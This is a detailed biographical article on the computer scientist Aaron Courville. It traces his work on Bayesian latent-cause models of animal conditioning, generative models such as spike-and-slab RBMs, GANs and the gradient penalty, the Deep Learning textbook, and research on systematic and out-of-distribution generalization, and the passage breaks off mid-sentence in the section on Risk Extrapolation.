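# Aaron Courville: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to Mila

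## Education and doctoral research on animal learning, to 2006

Aaron Courville is a Canadian computer scientist who works on deep learning, the part of artificial intelligence concerned with large neural networks. He is a professor at Université de Montréal, in its computer science and operations research department (DIRO), and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and in April 2025 he became Scientific Director of IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium. He wrote the textbook *Deep Learning* with Ian Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio. His doctorate was on how animals learn to predict food and danger, but it relied on several ideas that recur in his later work.

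### Basic concepts

In this field, a model is a mathematical function that takes some quantities as input and returns a prediction. Training a model means adjusting numbers in it, called parameters, until its predictions fit a set of examples. A neural network is a model made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, which are the network's parameters, then adds up the products and passes the result to other units. Researchers care most about generalization, which is how well a network predicts examples it was not trained on, and a network that has only memorized its training examples generalizes badly.

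Statisticians call a model discriminative if it predicts only one thing, such as whether food will follow a bell. A generative model describes how the data come about, including the bell as well as the food, and researchers can use it to explain observations or produce new examples. Many generative models contain latent variables, which nobody observes directly but which would account for the observations, as a single infection would account for both a fever and a rash.

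Bayesian inference is a rule for revising beliefs based on evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. The reasoner multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent by reward for the results of its actions. It has roots in the study of animals. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference learning, one of the standard RL algorithms, by extending a theory of conditioning.

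### From Toronto to Carnegie Mellon

Courville earned a bachelor's degree in Engineering Science and then a master's degree (MASc) at the University of Toronto, according to CIFAR's profile *Aaron Courville*. Neurotree, a user-edited database of academic lineages, lists him in its entry *Aaron C. Courville, Ph.D* as a research assistant to Berj Bardakjian at Toronto from 1993 to 1999. He did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, advised by the computer scientist David Touretzky and partly funded by a Canadian government fellowship. His other co-authors there were Nathaniel Daw, who began in Carnegie Mellon's computer science department and later moved to University College London, and Geoffrey Gordon of the university's Center for Automated Learning and Discovery.

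The notice of Courville's thesis defence, *CMU RI Defense* (2005), appeared on 16 October 2005. The university's record of the thesis, *A Latent Cause Model of Classical Conditioning* (2006), is dated June 2006. CIFAR lists his degree as computer science, but the defence notice and his papers from the period place him in the Robotics Institute.

### Associations and hidden causes

In a classical conditioning experiment, a researcher repeatedly presents a neutral stimulus, such as a bell or a light, together with something that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock. Eventually the animal salivates or freezes at the bell or light alone. Researchers take the strength of this response as a measure of how likely the animal thinks the food or shock is.

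On the older view, the animal learns associations. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner gave this view its best-known form in 1972. In their model, each stimulus has a weight, and the prediction *v* on a given trial is the sum of the weights of all the stimuli present. Each of those weights then changes in proportion to *r* − *v*, where *r* is the reinforcement (the food or shock). As *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* explains, if food follows stimulus A alone but never A and B together, B ends up with a negative weight that cancels A's.

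Courville instead assumed that animals attribute events to latent causes, which are unobserved events or states that they infer to explain what they observe. On this account, the bell and the food go together because something produces both, and learning is an attempt to recover the generative model behind the animal's experience. The animal has to estimate how strongly each cause is linked to each stimulus, as in the older theories, but it also has to work out how many causes there are and what each produces.

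Courville, Daw and colleagues, in *Model Uncertainty in Classical Conditioning* (2003), put this into mathematical form. Each cause is either active or inactive on a trial, and stimulus *j* appears with probability

P(yⱼ = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ − bⱼ))

Here xᵢ is 1 if cause *i* is active and 0 if not, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from cause *i* to stimulus *j*, and bⱼ is the stimulus's baseline. The authors assumed baselines of around −15, so a stimulus has less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing when no cause is active.

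A particular set of causes and links is a model structure, *m*. Given the animal's experience *D*, Bayes' rule weighs the possible structures against each other:

P(m | D) ∝ P(D | m) P(m), with P(D | m) = ∫ P(D | w, m) p(w | m) dw

The integral penalizes complexity. It averages the fit to the data over all the link strengths that the structure allows, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand, instead of taking only the best fit. A structure with many causes can accommodate many different histories of bells and shocks, but its probabilities over all possible histories must add up to one, so each history gets only a small probability. A simple structure concentrates its probability on fewer histories. If the data are among them, the simple structure has the better average fit, even when some setting of the complex one would have fitted more closely. Statisticians call this an automatic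 Occam's razor.

Courville and his coauthors added a second penalty by hand. Their prior P(m) shrinks by a factor of a thousand for each extra cause or link, so adding a second cause with three links makes a structure about a trillion times less probable before any evidence. They acknowledged that the automatic effect alone was not enough to reproduce the animals' behavior, and suggested that this was probably because their setting was extremely abstract. This is a weakness, because the number of trials at which the model changes its prediction depends partly on a penalty they chose.

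The model's forecast of a shock is an average over all structures, weighted by their posterior probabilities. No formula gives this average exactly, so the authors approximated it by random sampling, with at least five million steps in each run.

### Second-order conditioning and conditioned inhibition

The 2003 paper applies this approach to an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which more trials of the same kind reversed the animals' behavior. The animals received a footshock with a noise or buzzer (A) on 96 trials and with a train of clicks (B) on 8 trials. Some groups also had trials in which A came with a tone (X) and no shock. The groups differed only in the number of these A–X trials.

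| A with shock | A with X, no shock | B with shock | Response to X alone | Response to X with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 8 | no | yes |
| 96 | 4 | 8 | yes | yes |
| 96 | 48 | 8 | no | no |

After four A–X trials, the animals responded to X as though it predicted a shock, although no shock had ever followed it. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. After 48 such trials, X instead suppressed the response to B, an effect called conditioned inhibition.

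Courville and colleagues argued that four trials are too few to justify a complicated explanation. The most probable structures have a single cause behind A, B, X and the shock. In a typical one that they published, the link from the cause to the shock has strength 16 and the shock's baseline is −13, so the probability of a shock when the cause is active is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. X rarely occurs unless the cause is active, so hearing X means that a shock is probably coming. This structure is wrong about the four trials on which A and X came without a shock, but those errors count against it less than a second cause would.

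After 48 A–X trials, the errors count more heavily, and structures with a second cause become more probable than simpler ones. A negative weight in these structures cancels the link between B and the shock. In the simulations, the predicted probability of a shock after X was high for between two and eight A–X trials and then fell quickly. After ten trials, X already lowered the prediction that B produced. Courville and his co-authors also simulated a retardation test, in which X is followed by shocks. After 48 A–X trials, the model was slow to learn the new relationship, as the animals had been. When they fixed the more complex structure from the start, inhibition appeared at once, so the early second-order conditioning in the model comes entirely from uncertainty about the structure.

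Another simulation addressed a finding that does not fit the Rescorla–Wagner model. Presenting an inhibitor alone, without a shock, does not weaken its effect, and Williams and Overmier had found that doing so can even strengthen it. Courville and his co-authors started with eight A–X trials and added trials with X alone. After one X-alone trial, most of the probability still lay with structures that predicted a shock when X and B were presented together. Two or three X-alone trials shifted the probability toward structures that did not.

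The model treats all trials as interchangeable, whereas Yin and colleagues had found that their order also matters. *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition in Different Moments of the Same Training* (Muñiz-Diez, Muñiz-Moreno and Loy, 2021) supports the behavioral pattern but complicates the explanation. Rats were trained with food pellets over 20 sessions, with the total number of trials per session held constant. With eight trials of each type per session, second-order conditioning appeared early in training and inhibition at the end. With 14 food trials and only two A–X trials per session, the rats responded more to X in two of the early sessions and never developed inhibition. They had received 40 A–X trials by the end, four times as many as sufficed in the simulation. The procedures differ too much for this result to refute the model, but it suggests that the proportion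 of the two trial types matters as well as the running total.

The same reasoning about structure helped with an older dispute between two models of conditioning. Rescorla and Wagner's model adds up the effects of individual stimuli, while John Pearce's treats each combination of stimuli as its own unit, and each fails on experiments that the other explains. In *Similarity and discrimination in classical conditioning* (2004), Courville, Daw and Touretzky replaced Pearce's units with latent causes. One of their test cases was an experiment in which reinforcement follows A alone and the pair BC, but not all three together. Animals learn to tell A from ABC sooner than BC from ABC, and the simulation did too. The most probable structure had one cause after four blocks of trials, two after ten and three after twenty, by which point each type of trial had its own cause. Combinations that overlap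 heavily take longer to separate because a single cause describes them almost as well, so the preference for simpler structures makes the model generalize across them until separate causes fit the data sufficiently better.

### Surprise and timing

The second part of the thesis concerns learning in a changing world. Experiments had long shown that surprising events make animals learn faster, and Pearce and Geoffrey Hall had built this into an associative model in 1980 by letting the speed of learning about a stimulus depend on the size of the last prediction error. Their rule describes the effect but does not explain it. Courville, Daw and Touretzky offered an explanation in *Bayesian theories of conditioning in a changing world* (2006). In their model, the link strengths drift from trial to trial at an unknown rate, which the animal must also estimate. A surprising event is evidence that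 the rate is high, which would make old experience a poor guide, so the animal should give new experience more weight.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts, but an experiment by Blaisdell and colleagues distinguishes between them. An animal is slow to learn that a stimulus predicts a shock if it has already met that stimulus many times with no consequence. Adding a new, neutral stimulus during the shock training normally slows learning too. The experiment combined the two treatments and found that they counteracted each other. Pearce and Hall's rule cannot explain this because its measure of surprise depends only on reinforcement, and neither can any model that leaves out the statistics of neutral stimuli. Courville and colleagues took the result as support for generative models of learning.

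They also considered animals that receive food at random on half of the trials. Once the food stops, these animals keep responding for longer than animals that had received food every time. Pearce and Hall's rule implies that they should stop quickly, because random food is constantly surprising. In the Bayesian account, random food is not surprising as long as the odds stay the same, and its end is harder to notice when omissions were already frequent. Courville and his co-authors called their overall explanation tentative. Their curves matched the experiments only in general shape, and they cited one study, which measured how animals orient toward a stimulus, that favored Pearce and Hall.

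The third part, on timing, grew out of *Modeling Temporal Structure in Classical Conditioning* (2001), Courville's earliest work with his adviser, Touretzky. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves through a series of hidden states and each state tends to produce certain observations. Here each state stands for a moment in time, and a chain of states forms a timeline.

Ralph Miller's group had run the experiments that the model was meant to explain. In one, rats heard a tone followed immediately by clicks, 12 times. In a second phase, the tone came with a footshock, 8 times. When the shock immediately followed the tone, the rats later showed little response to the clicks. When it came five seconds after the tone, they responded to the clicks, even though clicks and shock had never occurred together. The rats behaved as if they had merged the two phases into one sequence. With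 the delayed shock, the merged sequence is tone, clicks, shock, so the clicks give warning of the shock. With the immediate shock, the clicks and shock coincide, so the clicks give no warning. Temporal difference learning cannot produce this result, because the first phase has no shock and therefore no prediction error to learn from.

Courville and Touretzky gave their model two timelines and ran it 20 times on each of three such experiments. It matched the animals' responses in all three because it fitted the second phase into the timeline from the first. When the two phases had no stimuli in common, it kept them on separate timelines. However, the model moved through time in rigid steps, and they had to assume that each timeline was long enough to hold a whole trial.

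### Later versions of the theory

In *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv at Princeton described their model as a direct descendant of Courville's theory, but they changed it in three ways. Only one cause is active on each trial, whereas Courville had allowed several to add up. The number of causes is also unlimited. After *t* trials, the prior probability that the next trial comes from an existing cause *k* is Nₖ/(t + α), where Nₖ is the number of trials already assigned to that cause, and the probability of a new cause is α/(t + α). Finally, the model updates its beliefs after every trial, while the sampling method in Courville's conference papers had to go back over all past trials each time. Courville had begun to address this last problem in his thesis and in later work with Daw.

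Gershman and colleagues mainly applied their model to renewal. A rat learns in one box that a tone predicts a shock, then learns in another box that it does not. When the rat returns to the first box, its fear returns too, which should not happen if training in the second box had erased the association. In the model, the two phases have different causes, and returning to the first box makes the first cause probable again. With α set to zero, the model could infer no new causes and reproduced the absence of renewal in rats with hippocampal damage and in rats younger than about 22 days. One limitation they listed was that, without an extra cue, the model could not explain why animals keep responding for longer after irregular reinforcement, a result that Courville's model of change does explain. *The computational nature of memory modification* later combined the latent-cause and associative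 traditions by placing Rescorla and Wagner's learned associations inside each latent cause.

In *Exploring a latent cause theory of classical conditioning* (2012), Gershman and Niv tested the theory by simulating a wide range of experiments to find out where it succeeds and where it fails. Their *Erratum to Gershman and Niv (2012), Learning & Behavior, 40, 255-268* (2020) reported a mistake in the central algorithm and three more in how they had applied the model to particular experiments. One of the three affected the simulation of an experiment in which a light predicts a tone, which in turn predicts food only some of the time. The corrected simulation still agreed with the rats' behavior, but the results had changed so much that the original conclusions no longer held. Another error showed that the model cannot represent a change in the size of a reward, because it treats reward as either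 present or absent. Nathaniel Daw, Courville's co-author from Pittsburgh, was one of two researchers Gershman and Niv thanked for pointing out the original errors.

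## Deep learning in Montreal, 2006 to 2017

Courville had moved to Université de Montréal by July 2006, when his article with colleagues on learning in a changing world listed DIRO as his address. There he joined the laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, a neural network specialist who had been a professor in the department since 1993, according to Justicia's *Yoshua Bengio*. No reliable source dates Courville's postdoctoral work or his first appointment as a professor. His address in 2006 does not show what post he held, and the Mila and CIFAR profiles omit both dates. An undated author note on FreeTechBooks describes him as an assistant professor and a member of Bengio's laboratory under its old name, LISA.

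Courville published his first paper on deep networks in 2007, the same year as his last on animal learning, according to the database entry *Aaron C. Courville*.

### From LISA to Mila

Mila dates itself to 1993, when Bengio founded LISA, the Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs. The name Mila began as an abbreviation of Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms and gradually replaced LISA. On members' pages that Mila (2016) posted in March 2016, one doctoral student listed himself at "MILA" and another in "Lisa Lab". In 2017 the institute took its current form as a partnership between Université de Montréal and McGill University, with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal.

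Mila's profile of Courville describes him as a "founding member", though he cannot have helped start the laboratory in 1993, when he was still in Toronto. Mila also uses the phrase in its profile of Pascal Vincent, another of Bengio's close collaborators, but lists Bengio himself as "Founder". Mila does not define "founding member", but it probably means that Courville belonged to the group that grew from one professor's laboratory into an institute.

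### Learning representations from unlabelled data

A computer receives a photograph as an array of pixel values, from which it is hard to tell what the photograph shows. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into designing features by hand, such as detectors for edges or textures. Bengio's group wanted networks to learn useful features themselves, largely from unlabelled data, which are much easier to collect than labelled examples.

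Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) reviewed this research in *Representation Learning* and argued that a good representation disentangles the factors that produced the data, such as an object's identity, its position and the lighting. These factors resemble the latent causes in Courville's thesis. Unlabelled data might help because a network that has found these factors needs fewer labelled examples if some of the factors also determine the labels.

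The review supports this with a counting argument. A clustering program that sorts images into *N* groups needs parameters in proportion to *N*, because each group has its own. A network with *k* on-or-off features can distinguish up to 2ᵏ kinds of image, so 20 features are enough for about a million. The gain comes from applying what the network learns about one feature to every image that has it. Depth adds to this reuse because later layers can combine the same early features in many ways. The argument does not establish whether training will find the right features.

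Courville's most distinctive contribution to this program was a new kind of restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). An RBM is a generative model with visible units for the data and hidden units for the features. It assigns a number called the energy to every combination of values, and combinations with low energy are more probable. In the standard version each hidden unit is binary, so it can register that a feature is present but not how strongly. Courville, Bergstra and Bengio (2011), in *A Spike and Slab Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, gave each hidden unit a binary "spike" *h* and a real-valued "slab" *s*. With one slab value per unit, the energy can take the form

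E(x, h, s) = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ²/2 + Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ²/2 − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢhⱼsⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel *i*, wᵢⱼ links that pixel to feature *j*, and the other parameters set how widely the pixels and slabs vary and how often each spike is on. Given the hidden units, each pixel follows a bell curve with mean (1/λᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼsⱼ. A feature contributes to the image only when its spike is 1, and the slab then sets the strength and sign of the contribution. Courville and his co-authors reported competitive results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. According to the survey *Boltzmann machines and energy-based models* (2017), spike-and-slab models can generate images with sharper boundaries than models with binary hidden units.

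Two competitions in 2011 tested whether features learned on one task helped with another. Bengio's group won the first, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. It used layer-wise pre-training, in which each layer of a network learns from unlabelled data before the next is added on top. The second took place at NIPS, another leading conference. *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio, 2012) describes the winning method, which kept the spikes and slabs but dropped the Boltzmann machine. The researchers designed its procedure for estimating the hidden values to run efficiently on graphics processors, so they could use many more features and training examples. CIFAR lists Courville as a member of both winning teams.

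In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work on a paper, and the last author has often supervised it. By that convention, the spike-and-slab RBM is mainly Courville's work and the competition method is mainly Goodfellow's. Goodfellow was then a doctoral student in the laboratory, and he, Courville and Bengio published together repeatedly from 2012 to 2014, according to ML Anthology. No record shows how much of the work on the review and the first competition was Courville's.

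### Generative adversarial networks

Boltzmann machines are hard to use in practice because turning their energies into probabilities requires dividing by a sum over every possible combination of values, which is far too large to compute. Researchers estimate the sum's effect with a Markov chain, a long series of small random changes to the model's state, but the chain can get stuck near one kind of image. Meanwhile, deep learning's greatest successes had come from discriminative networks, which didn't need this sampling.

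*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to train a generative model with the tools that worked for discriminative ones. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an example, such as an image. The discriminator *D* takes an example and estimates the probability that it is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

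Both networks share one objective:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, taken over real images *x* in the first term and over random inputs *z* in the second. V is highest when *D* gives real images a value near 1 and generated images a value near 0. Training adjusts *D* to raise V and *G* to lower it. This is a minimax problem, because the best generator minimizes the highest V that any discriminator can reach. The experiments alternated one update of the discriminator with one of the generator. The generator never receives real images directly. It learns from the gradient, which shows how small changes to a generated image would change the discriminator's output.

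For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple form. Let p(x) be the probability density of an image among the real data and q(x) its density among the generated images. The image contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the objective, and this is largest when

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If an image is three times as likely to come from the real data as from the generator, the discriminator's best output is 0.75. The discriminator learns the ratio of the two densities at each point, although neither network calculates either density.

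Putting this formula back into the objective gives

V = −log 4 + 2 JS(p, q)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. To calculate it, one takes the mixture m = (p + q)/2, finds the average of log(p/m) over real images and of log(q/m) over generated ones, and takes the mean of the two. The divergence is zero only if p and q are identical. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly, and the discriminator can then do no better than answer ½ every time.

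Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this point, but the proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the updates change the distribution q directly. Real training changes a network's parameters instead, and they acknowledged that the proof does not cover this case.

Their experimental evidence was modest. They estimated how much probability the generator gave to unseen test images, with higher scores being better. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225, against 214 for the best earlier model they compared. On a set of faces it scored 2,057, behind another model's 2,110. They warned that the measure has high variance and works poorly for high-dimensional data, and they did not claim that their images were better than those of existing methods. The main advance was that the method needed no Markov chain for training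 or generation.

Courville is the seventh of the GAN paper's eight authors, between Sherjil Ozair and Bengio. The paper does not list individual contributions, so it is not evidence that the central idea was his. The discriminator did use a component from a 2013 paper he co-wrote, maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. All five people who wrote that paper also co-wrote the GAN paper.

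Courville was also the last author of *Adversarially Learned Inference* (2016), which added a third network to the GAN. The original design could turn random numbers into an image but could not recover the numbers behind a given image. The third network does this, and the discriminator classifies pairs of images and numbers instead of images alone. At the optimum, the pairs that start from real images have the same distribution as those that start from random numbers.

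### Why training is unstable

The original paper already identified two problems. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the generator's poor images, so D(G(z)) is close to zero. log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat, and the generator gets little information about how to improve. The paper proposed training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which gives much stronger gradients early on. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) accordingly describes the minimax version as mostly of interest for theoretical analysis. The other problem arises if the generator changes too much while the discriminator stays fixed. The generator may then turn many different random inputs into the same few images that the current discriminator rates highly, a failure that researchers now call mode collapse.

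Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, traced the instability to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In their simplest example, the real data lie along a vertical line and the generator produces points on a parallel line. The divergence is zero when the lines coincide and log 2 at every other distance, so its slope cannot be used to move the generator's line closer to the data. The same problem arises with photographs. They occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and a generator's output is unlikely to overlap much with it, so the generator can learn less from the discriminator as the discriminator improves.

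Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the divergence with the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. For the parallel lines, it equals the size of θ, so it falls steadily as the lines get closer. To estimate it, they replaced the discriminator with a critic, a network that can give an image any real number as a score. The distance is the largest gap that a 1-Lipschitz critic can produce between the average scores of real and generated images. A critic is 1-Lipschitz if its scores for any two images differ by no more than the distance between the images. Without this limit, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by multiplying its scores.

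Arjovsky and colleagues kept the critic's slope bounded by clipping each of its weights to a small range, typically −0.01 to 0.01, after every update. They called this "a clearly terrible way" to impose the limit and invited others to improve on it.

### The gradient penalty

Courville's group did so within months in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), with Martin Arjovsky as third author and Courville as last. They first showed that clipping pushed a critic's weights toward the two ends of the permitted range and led to critics that captured only crude features of simple test distributions. In 12-layer networks, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping ranges they tried.

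Their alternative relies on the fact that a smooth function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when the size of its gradient never exceeds 1. They added a penalty to the critic's loss:

L = E[D(x̃)] − E[D(x)] + λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here *x* is a real image, x̃ is a generated one, and *D* is now the critic. Minimizing the first two terms widens the gap between the scores. The last term is a penalty that grows as ‖∇D(x̂)‖, the size of the critic's gradient at a point x̂, moves away from 1 in either direction. The authors set λ to 10 in all their experiments. They could not check the gradient everywhere, so for each pair of real and generated images they picked a random point on the straight line between the two, x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃, with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

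They justified this choice with a theorem about the best possible critic. Under mild conditions, its gradient has size 1 along the straight lines between real and generated points that are paired by the plan for moving one distribution onto the other with the least total movement. Training pairs the points at random instead, so the theorem motivates the penalty but doesn't prove that it enforces the limit, and the evidence for the penalty is mainly experimental.

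The broadest experiment tested reliability. The authors drew 200 network designs at random, varying features such as the number of layers, and trained each on small ImageNet photographs, once as a standard GAN and once with the gradient penalty. They measured success by the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier confidently assigns each generated picture to one category and the pictures together cover many categories.

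| Minimum score for success | Standard GAN succeeded | Gradient penalty succeeded | Neither succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 198 | 1 |
| 5 | 42 | 189 | 11 |
| 7 | 6 | 109 | 90 |

No design reached a score of 9 with either method. Gulrajani and colleagues cautioned that they had chosen the designs to show where their method works, and that these were not a representative sample. In a second test, on photographs of bedrooms, they compared four training methods on a standard GAN design and six variations. Only the gradient penalty trained every design with the same settings. One design had 101 layers in each network, and they believed nobody had trained a GAN with such deep networks before.

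The gains in image quality were smaller. On CIFAR-10 without labels, the method scored 7.86, a record at the time, but the previous best was 7.72 and the margins of error overlapped. With labels it scored 8.42, below a competing method's 8.59. With the same network design, its images were about as good as a standard GAN's, and training took longer. The authors attributed the record to the wider range of designs they could now try, which fits the results on the 200 random networks.

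They also trained a generator to write 32-character strings of English. It learned some of the statistics of the language but made frequent spelling errors, and they were unsure whether the approach would scale. When they trained large networks on only 1,000 images of digits, the critic overfitted and its loss no longer reliably indicated image quality.

The paper does not describe what each of its five authors contributed. Gulrajani is listed first and Courville last, which suggests that Gulrajani did most of the work and Courville supervised it.

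Diffusion models have since displaced GANs as the main method of generating images. To train one, researchers add random noise to real images and teach a network to predict the noise. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps until an image remains. Training is more stable than with a GAN because this is an ordinary prediction task with no opposing network. However, generating each image takes many passes through the network instead of one. Courville's publications reflect the change. *Aaron C. Courville* lists MelGAN, a GAN for generating audio, in 2019 and a theoretical paper on diffusion models in 2021.

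### The textbook

MIT Press published *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in 2016. It begins with the necessary mathematics, including linear algebra and probability, and the basics of machine learning. The middle part covers the networks then in practical use, such as convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for sequences, and how to train them. The last part covers research topics, including representation learning, Boltzmann machines and GANs. Courville also researched these topics, but the book does not credit chapters to individual authors.

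The book became a standard text for graduate courses, and its authors made it free to read online. Mila calls it "seminal", but is not a neutral judge of a book by its own members. The book's treatment of the mathematics and of basic training methods is less dated than its account of current research. It appeared the year before the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, so it covers neither. It mentions diffusion models only briefly and predates the gradient penalty. Its scope also excluded reinforcement learning, in which Courville later did much of his work.

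## Professorship, research chairs and work on generalization, 2018 to 2023

In December 2018 Courville became one of the first Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Funding for the chairs comes from the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a $125 million federal program that the government chose CIFAR to lead in 2017. According to CIFAR (2018), the chairs are meant to attract leading AI researchers to Canada and keep them there. Three national institutes, including Mila, nominate candidates, and an international committee reviews them. The first 29 chairs shared $30 million, an average of about $1 million each.

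Mila named Courville among the 2018 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so CIFAR's French profile of him is right to describe 2023 as a "nouveau mandat", or new term. CIFAR's English profile lists 2023 as the year of his appointment ("Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair – 2023").

Sources disagree about his academic rank. In 2018 Mila's announcement listed him as an assistant professor, but the McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs* gave his rank as associate professor. CIFAR and IVADO still list him as an associate professor, while Mila now lists him as a full professor. An older French version of Mila's profile lists him as an associate professor who already held his IVADO post, which began in April 2025. He was therefore probably promoted after that date, and CIFAR and IVADO have not updated their pages.

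In 2022 Courville also received a Canada Research Chair in Learning Representations that Generalize Systematically, which Mila and IVADO shorten to Systematic Generalization. The federal government funds the chair through its research granting agencies.

He was also a fellow of CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* program, which brings together neuroscientists and computer scientists. Fellows join by invitation and receive unrestricted annual research funding, according to CIFAR's *Fellows & Advisors*. Courville held the fellowship by 2018. CIFAR has not published an end date, but the fellowship has probably ended. The program renewed its mandate in 2025, and its current list of members does not include him. CIFAR has also removed the fellowship from the heading of his profile, though the text below still mentions it. IVADO's biography of him still mentions it too, but its 2025 notice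 of his appointment does not.

Mila lists Microsoft Research, Samsung, Hitachi, Meta, Sony (through a research award) and Google (through a Focused Research Award) as supporters of Courville's research, without giving amounts. In papers from these years, he and his co-authors also thank public funders, such as Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, and in one paper they thank the fashion group Ermenegildo Zegna. The acknowledgments cover all co-authors, so they do not show which grants were Courville's.

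### Systematic generalization

Courville had already worked for several years on systematic generalization, the problem the research chair is named after. It means handling new combinations of familiar parts. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of human thought systematicity in 1988, and researchers have argued since then about whether neural networks can have it. In an earlier experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, networks that had learned "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice" could not interpret "jump twice".

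Courville was the last author of *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018), which studied generalization using simple questions about pictures. Dzmitry Bahdanau, then at Mila and the Montreal company Element AI, was already known for introducing the attention mechanism in machine translation.

The researchers built a dataset called SQOOP. Each image contains five letters or digits in random positions, and the network has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an A to the left of a B. There are 36 characters and four relations (left, right, above and below), which gives 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. Both characters in the question always appear in the image. When the answer is no, the A is still to the left of some other character, and some other character is to the left of the B. The network therefore cannot answer by checking only one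 of the two characters.

In the hardest version, each first character has only one partner during training. A network might train on questions about A and K but none about A and B. It trains on 144 different questions and is tested on the other 4,896. Easier versions allow 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners. Every training set has a million examples, so the versions differ only in the variety of questions.

Bahdanau and colleagues compared four general-purpose networks with neural module networks, which consist of smaller networks that each do part of the task. Their module networks had three modules, arranged in a tree or a chain. In the tree, the first module receives the image and the first character, the second receives the image and the second character, and the third combines their outputs according to the relation. In the chain, the same modules pass their output from one to the next.

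| Model | Accuracy on the hardest version |
|---|---|
| Module network, tree layout | nearly 100% |
| MAC (general-purpose) | 86.3% |
| FiLM (general-purpose) | 65.3% |
| Module network, chain layout | barely above chance (50%) |

The other two general-purpose networks never fully learned the task, even when trained on all the questions. MAC's error rate varied widely around its average and was only about 0.5% in 3 of its 15 runs. In the successful runs, one part of the network attended mainly to the first character and another to the second, much as in the tree.

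These results support building structure into a network, but only if the structure suits the task. The chain had the same kind of modules as the tree but did worse than MAC and FiLM. It performed well when training covered every question, so its weakness was in generalizing.

The tree also depended on the researchers' knowledge of the task, since every SQOOP question has the same form, so they tested whether a network could find the layout itself. When the network started with a 10% probability on the tree, it failed to find the tree on the hardest version, and its error rate was 32% or 48%, depending on the type of module. With a starting probability of 50%, the error rate fell below 2% for both types. In another test, they fixed the tree but let the network learn which words each module should use. The average error rate was 27% with one partner per character and 3% with two.

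Learning the structure thus failed mainly in the cases where the structure mattered most. This is probably because a network can fit such a narrow set of training questions in several ways, and nothing in the training favors the one that generalizes. Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that networks may need explicit constraints or prior assumptions to reach systematic solutions.

Much of the group returned to the subject in 2019 with CLOSURE, which used more natural questions about three-dimensional scenes. Even a module network with the correct layout generalized badly to new combinations, which weakened the case for modules as a general solution. Other researchers moved on to tests with more complicated language. One of these, gSCAN, requires an agent to carry out written commands in a grid world (*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*, 2020).

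### Risk Extrapolation

SQOOP kept the training and test images as similar as possible and changed only the combinations in the questions. Often the images or other inputs also differ between training and testing. A network trained on photographs of cows in fields may fail to recognize a cow on a beach because it has learned to rely on the grass. Performing well on data that differ in kind from the training data is called out-of-distribution generalization.

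One approach is to train on data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. Ordinary training pools this data and minimizes the average error. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) proposed also making the errors similar across environments. Courville was the last author of the paper, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2021. David Krueger, the first author, later helped set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute and now leads Evitable, which campaigns to end the race to develop superintelligence, according to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*.

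The main version of the method, V-REx, minimizes

R(θ) = Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + β Var(R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ))

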